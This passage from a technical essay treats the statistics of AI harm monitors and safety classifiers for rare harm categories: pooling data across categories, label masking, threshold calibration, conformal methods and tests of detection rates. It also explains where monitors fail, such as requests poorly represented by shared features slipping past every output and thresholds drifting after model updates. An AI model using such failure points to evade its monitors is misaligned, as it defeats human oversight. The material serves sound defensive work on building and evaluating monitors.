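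Both failures are cases of too much pooling. Harmful conversations and French users are different categories, but the trained model treated them as one, as a multilevel model would with τ set to zero. The model could tell them apart before this training, so the training erased a difference it had already learned.

Overflowing does little damage if the monitor only has to raise an alarm and the policy also forbids the neighbouring harms. It may even help a rare category, because a cyber classifier that flags harm in general will catch some gambling scams. It becomes a problem when the neighbouring content is allowed, or when different teams handle different harms. Sticking matters whenever a policy changes. If an operator trains a monitor to flag all requests for help with gambling and later permits licensed sports betting, the monitor might keep flagging sports bets even if the new prompt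 allows them.

As a remedy, Martin and Roger tested training on general instructions as well, such as requests to explain or write something. Mixing the two kinds of data doesn't work well on its own, because a classification example contributes one token to the training loss while an instruction example contributes about 4,000. With 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples, the loss covered 3,000 classification tokens and about 800 million instruction tokens, which badly diluted the effect of the classification data.

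Doing all the classification training before the instruction training preserved most of the benefit at all three model sizes. Multiplying the classification penalty by 125 also helped. The later instruction training largely corrected both overflowing and sticking, and only slightly lowered performance on the original task.

Each Qwen3 model wrote the answers in its own instruction data, so the later stage trained it to behave roughly as it had before. This probably works like a penalty on moving too far from the original model. The later stage restores distinctions that the original model could already make, such as between a chemical weapon and a computer virus, but it can't add ones the model never had, such as a particular policy's distinction between discussing odds and giving betting advice.

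The researchers acknowledge that these experiments cover one family of models and a handful of tasks. The experiments also measure transfer from harmful requests to the behaviour of agents. The only evidence on transfer from one harm category to another is that a classifier trained on cyber harm also flagged chemical harm.

### Masking the labels that nobody knows

A developer can also preserve differences between categories by choosing which texts to use as negative examples. But harmful texts often belong to several categories, and their labels may name only one. For example, a request for a fake identity document may be labeled "fraud" but also count as an illegal activity. Using it as a negative example for illegal activities would train the network on a wrong label.

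Ovalle and colleagues deal with this in Iris Content Guard by masking. For each text x, the penalty is

Σ_k m_k(x) · [−y_k · log p_k(x) − (1 − y_k) · log(1 − p_k(x))],

where the mask m_k(x) is 1 if the label for category k is known and 0 if it isn't. A masked category contributes nothing, so the text has no direct effect on that category's output. A safe text is a negative for all 14 categories. A harmful text is a positive for the categories on its label and a negative for at most one other, which has to be unrelated to them. The developers call this negative a "far zero", and treat two categories as related if texts often violate both. They mask all the remaining categories.

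A cap limits each category to no more far zeros than it has positives. In the 14-category policy with gambling added, the gambling output has ten positives. Treating every missing label as a negative would give it 18,344 harmful texts as negatives from cybercrime, offensive language and self-harm alone. The output could then reach a very low penalty by giving every harmful text a low score. With the cap, it would get at most ten far zeros. The cap doesn't apply to safe texts, so a rare category still has many more negatives than positives.

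Masking probably also increases pooling. If all outputs learn mainly to separate harmful text from safe text, the features that mark harm in general will be useful to each of them, and the outputs will tend to rise together. Far zeros push the outputs apart only for unrelated categories. The gambling output would learn from a few examples that a request for malware isn't gambling, but it would learn nothing directly about how gambling differs from fraud.

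The developers trained on 60,361 records labelled by a group of language models, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Another 106,978 records had no labels, so a larger "teacher" network supplied a probability for each category, averaged over three training runs. Averaging reduces noise from training, but it can't make up for a category that was rare in the teacher's own data.

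### Detection by any output and by the right one

Iris Content Guard detected 78.6% of harmful requests when an alarm from any of its 14 outputs counted. At the same threshold, the output for the request's own category caught 75.3% by itself. For responses, the figures were 93.2% and 91.5%.

The counts that Ovalle and colleagues publish also show how often another category's output caught a request that its own output had missed.

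| Category of request | Missed by its own output | Of these, caught by another output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Coercive control | 21 | 7 | 33% |
| Illegal activities | 37 | 11 | 30% |
| Fraud | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| Child safety (non-sexual) | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| Chemical weapons | 64 | 3 | 5% |
| Biological weapons | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Privacy | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| All 14 categories | 365 | 48 | 13% |

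Outputs for other harm categories help catch a request where the category definitions overlap, as those of sexual content and sex crimes do. Similarly, the fraud output would have a fair chance of catching a gambling request that also involves a scam, but not one that only asks for betting tips. The other outputs hardly help with chemical weapons, even though the policy has separate outputs for biological and nuclear weapons. All the outputs use the same features, so a request that those features represent poorly is likely to get past every output.

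The comparison is limited evidence about pooling. Each category's own output already benefits from the shared network, so 75.3% doesn't measure how well a separately trained detector would do. The single threshold also puts the individual outputs at a disadvantage, because the 5% limit on false alarms applies to all 14 outputs together. One output alone probably flags fewer safe requests, so it could use a lower threshold and catch more harmful ones.

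Iris Content Guard shows that a shared network can work well across 14 categories, but not whether sharing is the reason or whether the rare categories gained from it. Ovalle and colleagues don't compare the network with 14 separate ones or with a single-output version. They also don't report results without masking, without the cap on far zeros or without the teacher, and they don't give the number of training examples per category.

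### Sibling categories as negatives

In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite choice: they deliberately use closely related categories, which they call siblings, as negatives. Their classifier, a three-billion-parameter model from Mistral, answers a yes-or-no question about a text.

In part of the training data, a harmful text is paired with a question about the category it violates, labelled "yes", and a question about one it doesn't, labelled "no". The developers also generated about 4.4 million examples from a policy with 73 narrow categories. For these, a language model rewrites a safe text so that it violates one category but not a sibling category, and writes a question about each. In one example, a text encouraging someone to set fire to a house is labelled "yes" for physical violence and "no" for a sibling category.

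Rewriting text to violate chosen categories avoids the false negatives that led to masking in Iris Content Guard, because the writer knows which categories the text is meant to violate. This works only if the rewriting succeeds. For existing data with incomplete labels, Calvi and colleagues have another language model check each label and discard the examples where it disagrees. An operator could also choose the categories before writing gambling examples. A request to rig a poker game is both gambling and fraud, so it should not be a negative for either, but a phishing email can safely be a negative for gambling.

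To test the method, the developers designed a second policy with different names and boundaries. Most of its harms also appear in the training policy, so this is mainly a test of new boundaries. Each negative in the test is a harmful text that belongs to a sibling category and doesn't match the question. The last column of the table follows from the published accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and detection rate, but isn't in the paper.

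| Training | Detection rate | Precision | F1 | Sibling texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 46.0% | 90.8% | 61.1% | about 8% |
| Public and generated data | 95.0% | 75.9% | 84.4% | about 53% |
| Merged model | 85.7% | 92.0% | 88.7% | about 13% |

Adding the generated data raised F1 by 23 points, which Calvi and colleagues take as evidence that the model adapts to new policies. But most of the gain came from answering "yes" more often. About 64% of the test items are positives, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 78%. With the generated data, the model also began to flag about half of the sibling texts, a mistake that sibling negatives should prevent. The gap between its detection rate and the rate at which it wrongly flagged siblings rose only from 38 points to 42.

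The way the developers built the data may explain this. A text that violates a narrow category also violates the broader ones above it, so they added a "yes" example for each level of the policy. One rewritten text can therefore produce several "yes" examples but only one "no". The model trained on public data had also seen questions about absent categories, so the comparison tests the generated data as a whole and can't isolate the effect of sibling negatives.

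The best result came from merging models. The developers combined the weights of three networks, taking 60% from the one trained on all the data, 30% from the one trained on public data, and 10% from a general instruction-following model. The merged model kept most of the gain in detection rate and flagged far fewer sibling texts, which widened the difference to 73 points. On Aegis 2.0, a general safety benchmark, the generated data had lowered F1 from 88.5% to 87.1%, and merging raised it to 88.0%.

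Merging resembles the weighted average in the shrinkage formula, applied to whole networks. The developers chose the proportions by hand and used the same ones for every category, however many examples it had. All the versions used a fixed threshold of 0.5. The model trained on all the data may simply have scored everything higher, in which case raising the threshold would have removed some of its false alarms without merging.

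## Setting alarm thresholds for each category

A monitor with a good AUC can still raise thousands of false alarms, because an upward shift in all its scores can push harmless requests over the alarm threshold without changing how requests are ranked.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used the 450 prompts of XSTest to train probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models that developers had trained further from the same base. AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, so the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before.

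The thresholds did not carry over to another benchmark, OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At the default threshold of 0.5, the base models' probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A better threshold would fix only part of this, because the probes also ranked OR-Bench prompts less well, with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.84 compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest.

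In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model while keeping the prompts and threshold fixed. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC never moved by more than 0.0058. They then rescored stored harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold, which needed no new labels and returned the rate to the target in all nine comparisons from the study's first phase.

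A change in harmless traffic can make a threshold as unreliable as a change of model can. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set a 5% false-alarm limit using 200 curated instructions. A linear probe on Llama 2 then flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of harmless prompts flagged 27% to 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail that raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, then flagged 7.8% and 35.9% of their harmless replies to new kinds of task. Sampling noise can't explain either increase, since zero alarms in 192 independent cases would put the true rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence.

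### Limits on false alarms and targets for detection

An operator can choose a threshold to limit false alarms, which requires negative examples, or to reach a target detection rate, which requires positive examples. A shortage of positives therefore mainly affects the second choice.

To limit false positives, the operator scores harmless texts and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. If the threshold is the highest of m harmless scores, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds a limit a is (1 − a)^m. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates, for factory inspection, that keeping this chance below 5% takes 299 samples for a 1% limit. A 0.5% limit takes 598. The texts must be independent and representative of real traffic. Most operators have far more harmless texts than they need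 and can use the same ones for every category, so pooling does little to improve this threshold.

The exception is harmless requests that resemble the harm. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with cyberattacks look very similar to common requests for help with defence. Suppose questions about betting law make up one in 1,000 harmless requests and the gambling monitor flags 40% of them. Those flags add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, so the monitor could still meet a 0.5% limit. The operator needs to test the monitor separately on such questions, and examples from other categories can't replace them.

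To set a threshold that meets a detection target, the operator needs the scores of positives. If the target is 90% and there are only ten gambling requests, the natural threshold is the lowest of their ten scores. A new gambling request has a 10 in 11 chance of scoring above it, averaged over the samples of ten that the operator might have drawn. But the threshold from the ten requests actually drawn could detect anywhere from about 69% to nearly 100% of gambling requests. With 100 positives, the range is 84% to 95%.

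### Conformal thresholds and clusters of categories

Conformal prediction is based on choosing a threshold from the rank of past scores. For classification, it usually returns a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It includes a label if the classifier's score for that label passes a threshold. For a harm monitor, including the label "gambling" corresponds to raising a gambling alarm.

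A single threshold for all classes guarantees coverage only on average over all examples. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the right label for 89.8% of photographs overall, but for 99.2% of flamingos and only 50.8% of water jugs.

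Class-conditional conformal prediction gives each class its own threshold. For a class with n positives and an allowed miss rate α (alpha), the threshold is the k-th highest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If a new positive is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is flagged with probability at least 1 − α, whichever classifier is used. But this doesn't limit false alarms. With a 90% target, if the lowest-scoring of the ten gambling requests scored 0.02, the threshold would be 0.02. With fewer than nine positives, k is larger than n, and the monitor has to flag everything to keep the guarantee.

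Ding and colleagues propose a compromise that pools classes with similar scores:

1. Split the labelled examples at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarise each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
3. Group classes with similar quantiles by k-means clustering, giving more weight to classes with more examples. Classes with too few examples go into a "null" cluster.
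4. In the second part, set one threshold for each cluster using the examples of all its classes. The null cluster gets the threshold calculated from all the examples.

The guarantee then applies to each cluster as a whole. It also applies to each class if all the classes in a cluster have the same score distribution. If the distributions differ, let ε be the largest gap between any two classes in the same cluster in the share of examples scoring below any given value. Each class outside the null cluster then has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. Nobody knows ε exactly, and it is hardest to estimate for the smallest classes.

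The table gives results at a 90% target for ImageNet and for iNaturalist, a wildlife photograph collection with 663 classes of very unequal size. The first number in each cell is the average gap, in percentage points, between a class's coverage and 90%. The second is the average number of labels in a set, so a large number corresponds to a monitor that raises many needless alarms.

| Data set and average examples per class | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Clustered |
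|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 7.7 / 354.4 | 4.9 / 2.5 |
| ImageNet, 20 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.4 / 23.0 | 3.9 / 2.7 |
| ImageNet, 75 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 2.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.7 |
| iNaturalist, 10 | 7.0 / 3.1 | 8.7 / 469.4 | 6.9 / 3.1 |
| iNaturalist, 75 | 7.0 / 3.2 | 4.8 / 55.3 | 5.3 / 3.8 |

Clustering helped most with 20 to 50 examples per class. With ten examples per class, it was barely better than a single threshold, and Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten.

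The method is also hard to apply to a harm policy because it needs many classes. Ding and colleagues calculate the number of clusters from the number of classes and the size of the rarest one. For 15 categories, the rarest with ten examples, their formula gives 0.83, which rounds down to zero clusters. Even with a different formula, splitting the ten gambling requests would probably leave too few in the first part, so gambling would go into the null cluster and get the completely pooled threshold.

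*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also considers grouping classes by a known hierarchy. That would place gambling in a group without using any gambling scores, but it might be the wrong group.

### Later work on rare classes

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, replace the clusters with a weighted average of a class's own threshold and the common one. This has the same form as the shrinkage formula, except that the weight is the same for every class, however many examples the class has. The proven overall coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, though in their experiments coverage stayed close to the target.

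They also propose dividing a class's predicted probability by its frequency, so that rare classes pass the threshold more easily. On photographs of 1,081 plant species, with a target of 90% overall coverage, a single ordinary threshold left 421 species with coverage below 50%. Dividing by frequency reduced that to 180 species and increased the average set from 1.57 labels to 2.57. Using a separate threshold for each species left none below 50%, but the average set had 780 labels.

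A weighted version multiplies the ratio by the importance of the class. In a harm policy, two equally serious categories would then have thresholds proportional to their frequency, and the chemical weapons category could have a lower threshold than its frequency alone implies.

Dividing by frequency approximately gives the smallest sets for a given macro-coverage, which is the equally weighted average of the classes' coverage. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) prove a guarantee for this average in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*. For 15 equally weighted categories, the rarest with ten examples, the operator has to aim for only 90.7% to guarantee 90%. But the average could still be 90% if gambling had no coverage and the other 14 categories had 96.4%. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) narrows the coverage gap between common and rare classes,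 but it too guarantees only overall coverage.

A new category may have no examples to spare for setting a threshold. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) predicts the difference between a class's threshold and the common one from properties of the classifier's weights, such as how close the class's weights are to those of other classes. On ImageNet classes with no calibration examples, this raised the worst class's coverage by 5.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0). The method worked only when the predictions were shrunk to about a tenth of their size. Coverage of the worst class was 58 points lower with the full-size predictions than with the shrunken ones. The regression uses nine descriptors and needs at least 11 labelled classes, so a policy with 14 categories would barely have enough.

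*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) tests conformal prediction on prompts with 13 harm categories and a "safe" label. The method receives the true label only when it passes a request to a person or a stronger model. The guarantee again applies overall rather than to each category, so it could hold even if the monitor missed most requests in a rare category.

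### Pooling a detection threshold

None of these methods adjusts the amount of pooling to the amount of data in each category. An operator could make that adjustment by assuming that the log-odds scores of positives are normally distributed in every category, with the same standard deviation s but different means. The spread of 7 points in Iris Content Guard's detection rates would then correspond to a spread of about 0.25s in the means. The mean of ten scores has a standard error of 0.32s, so the weight formula gives gambling's own mean a weight of 0.38.

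The table gives the range that would contain the true detection rate about two-thirds of the time when the operator aims for 90%. The ranges assume that s and the common mean are known.

| Basis of the threshold | True detection rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the ten scores | 83–98% |
| Mean of the ten scores | 83–94% |
| Mean over all categories | 85–94% |
| Partially pooled mean | 86–93% |

Most of the improvement comes from assuming a common shape, because all ten scores then help to set the threshold. The partially pooled threshold is only slightly better than the common one for a typical category, but the difference is larger for an unusual one. If gambling were as hard to detect as chemical weapons, the common threshold would catch about 78% of gambling requests and the partially pooled one about 83%. However, the conformal guarantee no longer applies, and a few gambling requests with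 unusually low scores would violate the assumption of a common shape.

### The combined false-positive budget

Separate thresholds also produce separate false alarms. If each of 14 category alarms flags 0.5% of harmless traffic and the alarms are independent, the share that sets off at least one is

1 − 0.995^14 = 6.8%.

The combined false-alarm rate is 0.5% if the same harmless requests set off every alarm, and 7% if no request sets off more than one. Alarms that share a network probably overlap partly, so the operator should measure the combined rate directly. Iris Content Guard avoids the problem by applying one threshold to the highest of its 14 scores, but Ovalle and colleagues also suggest separate thresholds for teams that want to treat harms differently. They advise choosing thresholds on a labelled sample of the team's own conversations. Even on their own test set, the default threshold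 of 0.5 flagged 11.6% of safe requests.

The operator can keep the total at 0.5%, whatever the overlap, by giving each alarm a fourteenth of the budget, or 0.036%. Checking a limit that low takes about 8,400 harmless texts by the earlier formula, instead of 598. An equal split is rarely best, because a severe harm may deserve a larger share and a category that the detector separates cleanly needs less.

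### Precision when harm is rare

Suppose one request in 100,000 is about gambling, and the monitor catches 80% of those while flagging 0.5% of the rest. Among a million requests, ten are about gambling and the monitor catches eight. It also flags about 5,000 others, so precision is

8 / (8 + 5,000) = 0.16%.

About one alarm in 626 is correct. Catching all ten harmful texts would raise that only to about one in 500, so a better detection rate hardly helps. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about eight in a million, and confirming that rate would require testing the monitor on roughly 375,000 harmless texts.

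A second check can make these alarms usable. Kramár and colleagues use a probe for the clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. If a second monitor kept 90% of the true gambling alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about seven true and 50 false alarms would remain, for a precision of 13%. This result requires the two monitors to make largely independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both respond to the topic instead of the harm.

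### Correcting scores for the base rate

Training data usually contain a much larger share of harm than real traffic, so a score of 0.99 does not mean a 99% chance of harm. If the share of positives is r_train in training and r_use in real traffic, the correction is

log-odds in use = log-odds in training + ln[r_use / (1 − r_use)] − ln[r_train / (1 − r_train)].

With balanced training data, the last term is zero. If one case in 100,000 is positive, the correction subtracts 11.5 from the log-odds. A score of 0.99 then becomes a probability of about 0.1%, and a score must reach 0.99999 before harm is as likely as not.

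The correction doesn't change how requests rank within a category, but it matters when an operator compares scores across categories. Suppose the gambling output, trained on ten positives and 1,750 negatives, scores a request at 0.5, while a cybercrime output trained on balanced data scores it at 0.9. If both harms occur once in 100,000 requests, the corrected probabilities are 0.17% for gambling and 0.009% for cybercrime, which reverses the order. The category offsets in a multilevel model also reflect these differences in training data, so pooling without the correction would pull gambling's offset toward those of categories with a different mix of positives and negatives.

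The formula assumes that the original scores are accurate probabilities for the training mix, and that positives and negatives each look the same in training as in use. The first assumption fails if the probe fits its ten positives perfectly, and the second may fail if harmless traffic includes many questions about betting law. The base rate of a new category is also uncertain, and a tenfold error in it shifts the log-odds by 2.3. An operator who only wants to limit false alarms can avoid these assumptions by setting the threshold directly on recent harmless traffic.

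## Testing whether pooling helped a rare category

After pooling detectors or thresholds, an operator still has to check whether the monitor does better on gambling. The overall score can't show this, because the ten gambling requests hardly affect it.

### Averages and the worst category

Suppose two monitors each cover 15 categories. Monitor A catches 80% of the positives in every category, while monitor B catches 84% in fourteen of them and 24% in gambling. Averaged over categories, both score 80%. Averaged over positives, with 100 in each established category and ten in gambling, A scores 80% and B scores 83.6%, so B ranks higher even though it misses 76% of gambling requests.

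*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from the UK AI Security Institute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions and 47% of 1,257 coding problems. Its average is 78% if every item has equal weight, but 66% if the two subjects do. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer programs, recommends calculating a success rate for each program before combining them. Giving each category equal weight would still not distinguish monitor A from monitor B, so the operator needs the result for each category.

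Reporting only the worst category tends to understate its true rate, because the lowest observed rate is partly low by chance. If 14 categories all have a true rate of 80% and 100 test positives each, the lowest observed rate will average about 73%. With 1,000 positives each, it will average about 78%. A comparison of worst categories therefore needs large test sets, or a category that the operator names before seeing the results.

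### Leaving a category out and thinning it

The simplest test removes a category from the training data and measures how well the monitor still detects it, as Islam and Surdeanu did with four topics. This shows what the other categories contribute before the removed category has any confirmed examples. It can't show whether partial pooling is better than the alternatives, because without positives a separate detector can't be trained and the multilevel model uses only the shared weights.

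Thinning means training on only a few examples of a well-labelled category, and it also helps to choose τ. With cybercrime, the operator could set aside 2,000 positives for testing and train on only 5, 10, 25 or 100 of the rest. The operator could still measure the detection rate with a standard error of about one percentage point.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design to test pooled performance estimates. The study treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew 5,000 of them as a test set for a model that predicts readmission. Patients were divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients in a test set. James–Stein shrinkage, empirical Bayes and a regression method all gave much more accurate estimates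 than each group's own rate, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The empirical Bayes version estimates τ² with the same formula as the Iris calculation. These results support pooling performance estimates, but the study did not retrain the model, so they are not evidence for or against pooling its weights.

Thinning to several sizes also lets the operator measure the benefit of pooling as a number of labelled examples. Goyal and colleagues make a similar comparison when they train probes at many combinations of data, model access and probe size, then look for combinations that perform equally well. If a partially pooled detector with 10 positives matched a separate one with 40, pooling would be worth 30 labelled positives. The operator could compare that benefit with the cost of collecting 30 more.

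### How natural rarity differs

Ten cybercrime requests drawn at random from thousands are more varied than ten gambling requests from one cluster of traffic. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures how much this kind of variety affects test scores, using mathematics problems that a benchmark generates from templates. When a model was tested on different draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points if the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points if they came from ten.

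The usual correction is the design effect. If results from the same source have a correlation of ρ (a different quantity from the ρ of the multilevel model) and each source supplies m items, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

Qiu estimates ρ at 0.74 for the mathematics templates and 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software repository. At those values, ten requests from one cluster carry as much information as 1.3 and 7.5 independent requests, respectively. We can't tell from a single cluster which value of ρ is closer to the one for gambling.

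Near-copies are also less useful for training than varied examples, so borrowing from other categories helps relatively more than a random thinning test would suggest. The operator can simulate a set of near-copies by drawing all ten training positives from one cluster of cybercrime requests, then compare the result with random draws.

Other differences make pooling look better in a thinning test than it would on a new category. A new category may exist because the current monitor misses it, so it probably has less in common with the other categories than cybercrime does. Cybercrime examples can also remain in the training data without that label, since most harmful examples in the 14-category policy have no category label and many of them may be cybercrime. Unless the operator removes these, the shared detector may still learn from far more than ten cybercrime examples.

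Qiu made a similar mistake in an early analysis. The split put each template in only one part of the data, but between 28 and 37 of the original questions behind the templates appeared in both parts as easier or harder versions. The main results hardly changed after Qiu fixed this, although a pooled detector might benefit more from such a leak.

### A complete comparison

No published study appears to have compared all the pooling options on thinned harm categories. An operator could do so as follows:

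1. Choose several large categories, including one that has little in common with the rest, as copyright did in Islam and Surdeanu's test. Set aside test positives for each, keeping near-copies on the same side of the split.
2. Thin one category at a time to 5, 10, 25 and 100 training positives, with 50 random draws at each size. Give every method the same draws, the same harmless texts and the full data of the other categories.
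3. Fit a separate detector, a single detector for all harms, a multilevel model, and a version that protects outliers, such as Duan and Wang's. Choose τ and the other penalties without using the thinned category's test data.
4. Set each detector's threshold to flag 0.5% of one collection of harmless texts, then check the rate on a second collection that includes harmless questions about the same subject.
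5. Record the detection rate for every category, including those that kept all their data.

With five categories, this takes 4,000 fits. That is feasible for linear probes because the operator has to compute the activations only once. Recording results for every category matters because pooling could improve a rare category while making another worse.

The operator should look at the spread over draws as well as the average. Suppose one method catches 70% on average but less than 40% in the worst tenth of draws, while another averages 68% and rarely falls below 60%. An operator with a new category gets only one set of ten positives, so they may well prefer the second method.

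Repeated draws don't replace additional categories. If two methods were equally good in general, one or the other would win in every category one time in four with three categories, and one time in 16 with five. Fifty draws make the result for each category more precise but don't change those odds. They also don't remove the noise in the test set, because every draw uses the same one.

### How many positives reveal a 10-point difference

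Suppose partial pooling raises the true detection rate from 70% to 80%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% significance test. If each detector gets its own sample of positives, the number needed for each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.7 · 0.3 + 0.8 · 0.2) / 0.1² = 290.

Testing both detectors on the same positives is more efficient, because a request that both catch or both miss adds no noise to the comparison. Let u be the share of positives on which they disagree and d the difference in detection rates. Then

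n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (u − d²) / d².

| Test | 10-point difference | 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate positives for each detector | 290 each | 1,090 each |
| Same positives, disagreement on 20% | 150 | 620 |
| Same positives, disagreement on 12% | 85 | 370 |

Ten positives are far too few to test whether pooling helped. For an exact paired test to reach the 5% level, the new detector would have to catch six requests that the old one missed and miss none that the old one caught, which is a 60-point difference in recall.

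Clustering raises these numbers. With ten positives per cluster, 150 would become about 200 under one of Qiu's two correlations and 1,150 under the other. The relevant correlation here is the within-cluster correlation of the difference between two detectors, which may be lower than the correlation in either detector's results.

The operator can estimate it from other monitors or categories, and has to use such data to get an error bar when there is only one cluster. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, Qiu used the results of ten earlier systems to predict how much more scores would vary if the tasks came from fewer repositories. For the typical system among 119 others, the predictions were within 3% as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, 95% intervals based on resampling repositories almost never contained the true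 score, because there was only one to resample. Widening ordinary intervals with the correlation from the earlier systems brought coverage back to about 95%.

### Multilevel models of test results

A multilevel model can also describe the test results themselves. If category k has n_k positives and the monitor catches c_k of them, the logistic version is

c_k ~ Binomial(n_k, θ_k), log-odds of θ_k = μ + a_k, a_k ~ Normal(0, τ),

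where μ is now the average log-odds and τ is the spread on that scale. The beta-binomial version draws θ_k from a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration d, which is large when the categories are alike. If μ and d are known, the pooled estimate is

(c_k + d · μ) / (n_k + d).

Here d plays the same role as σ²/τ² in the weight formula. For Iris Content Guard, d is about 32, and the estimate for gambling is again 79%.

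The same model can estimate a separate rate for each cluster of related items within a category. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it was the only method whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size, from 3 items to 100. But the operator has to know which items belong to which cluster. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray infer the clusters from how similar the prompts are, and report errors 4% to 73% smaller on tests of resistance to attack.

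HiBayES applies models of this kind to AI evaluations, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it even for tests with fewer than 20 data points. One of their examples uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. The agents usually either passed nearly every attempt at a task or failed nearly every one, so ten attempts gave little more information than one. A binomial model doesn't fit this pattern well, so they use a beta-binomial model instead. A monitor would probably also catch or miss nearly all of ten rewordings of one gambling request.

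An operator should check the priors from these examples before reusing them. In the comparison of coding and reasoning, the prior gives a 95% probability that the spread between subjects is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 3 percentage points at Iris Content Guard's average rate. The estimated spread in the Iris data is about 7 points. The prior hardly matters with thousands of questions per subject, but with ten positives it would pull the estimate for gambling almost all the way to the average.

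The rule that Luettgau and colleagues use to declare two systems equal is also unsafe for rare categories. They treat performance as equivalent when the narrower of two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. With ten positives, the wide interval contains almost any plausible rate, so anyone applying the rule would mistake a lack of data for equality. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in the share of readmissions that the model missed, but concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether there was one. A better test of equality estimates the probability that the difference is smaller than some margin, such as five points.

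*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares multilevel models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of items. The multilevel model's estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since complete pooling gives an even more stable estimate for gambling that could be far from the truth.

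The shared distribution can also come from other test sets. The multi-task version of *SureMap* combines summary results from several customers who use the same AI model, and it improved accuracy even with one additional customer. A safety team could use an older monitor's results for each category, or those of another company with the same monitor, without exchanging any harmful requests.

A model of the thinning experiment can express the log-odds of detection as the sum of effects for the method, the category, each combination of method and category, and the draw. The spread of the combination effects shows whether a method helps all categories about equally or helps some and harms others. With five categories, the estimate of this spread will be very uncertain, so the operator should also publish the result for each category.

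### Publishing the count beside the estimate

A pooled estimate alone doesn't reveal how much of it came from the category's own data. A raw rate alone looks more certain than it is. Publishing both takes one extra column or two:

| Category | Caught / positives | Interval from own data | Pooled estimate | Pooled interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 96 / 157 | 53–68% | 64% | 57–71% |
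| Gambling (hypothetical) | 8 / 10 | 49–94% | 79% | 66–90% |

The pooled columns use the beta-binomial model and treat μ and d as known. For gambling, the difference between the two intervals shows how much the pooled result depends on assuming that gambling resembles the other categories. For chemical weapons, readers can see that pooling raised the estimate and decide whether to accept that. Reporting the counts also keeps warning signs visible, such as the four catches out of ten for wildlife trafficking, which plain shrinkage turned into 70%. Anyone who disagrees with the prior can redo the calculation from the counts.

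*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* is stricter, and its software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That is a reasonable default when users may not check the software's assumptions. But a safety team still has to make decisions about gambling, and a count with a wide interval is more useful for that than no result.

### When people disagree about the labels

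All these calculations assume that the positive labels are correct. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) studied 101,286 safety ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Its multilevel model gives every rater and every conversation its own effect, which separates the rater's strictness from the conversation's harmfulness. These two effects alone explained about 59% of the variance in the ratings.

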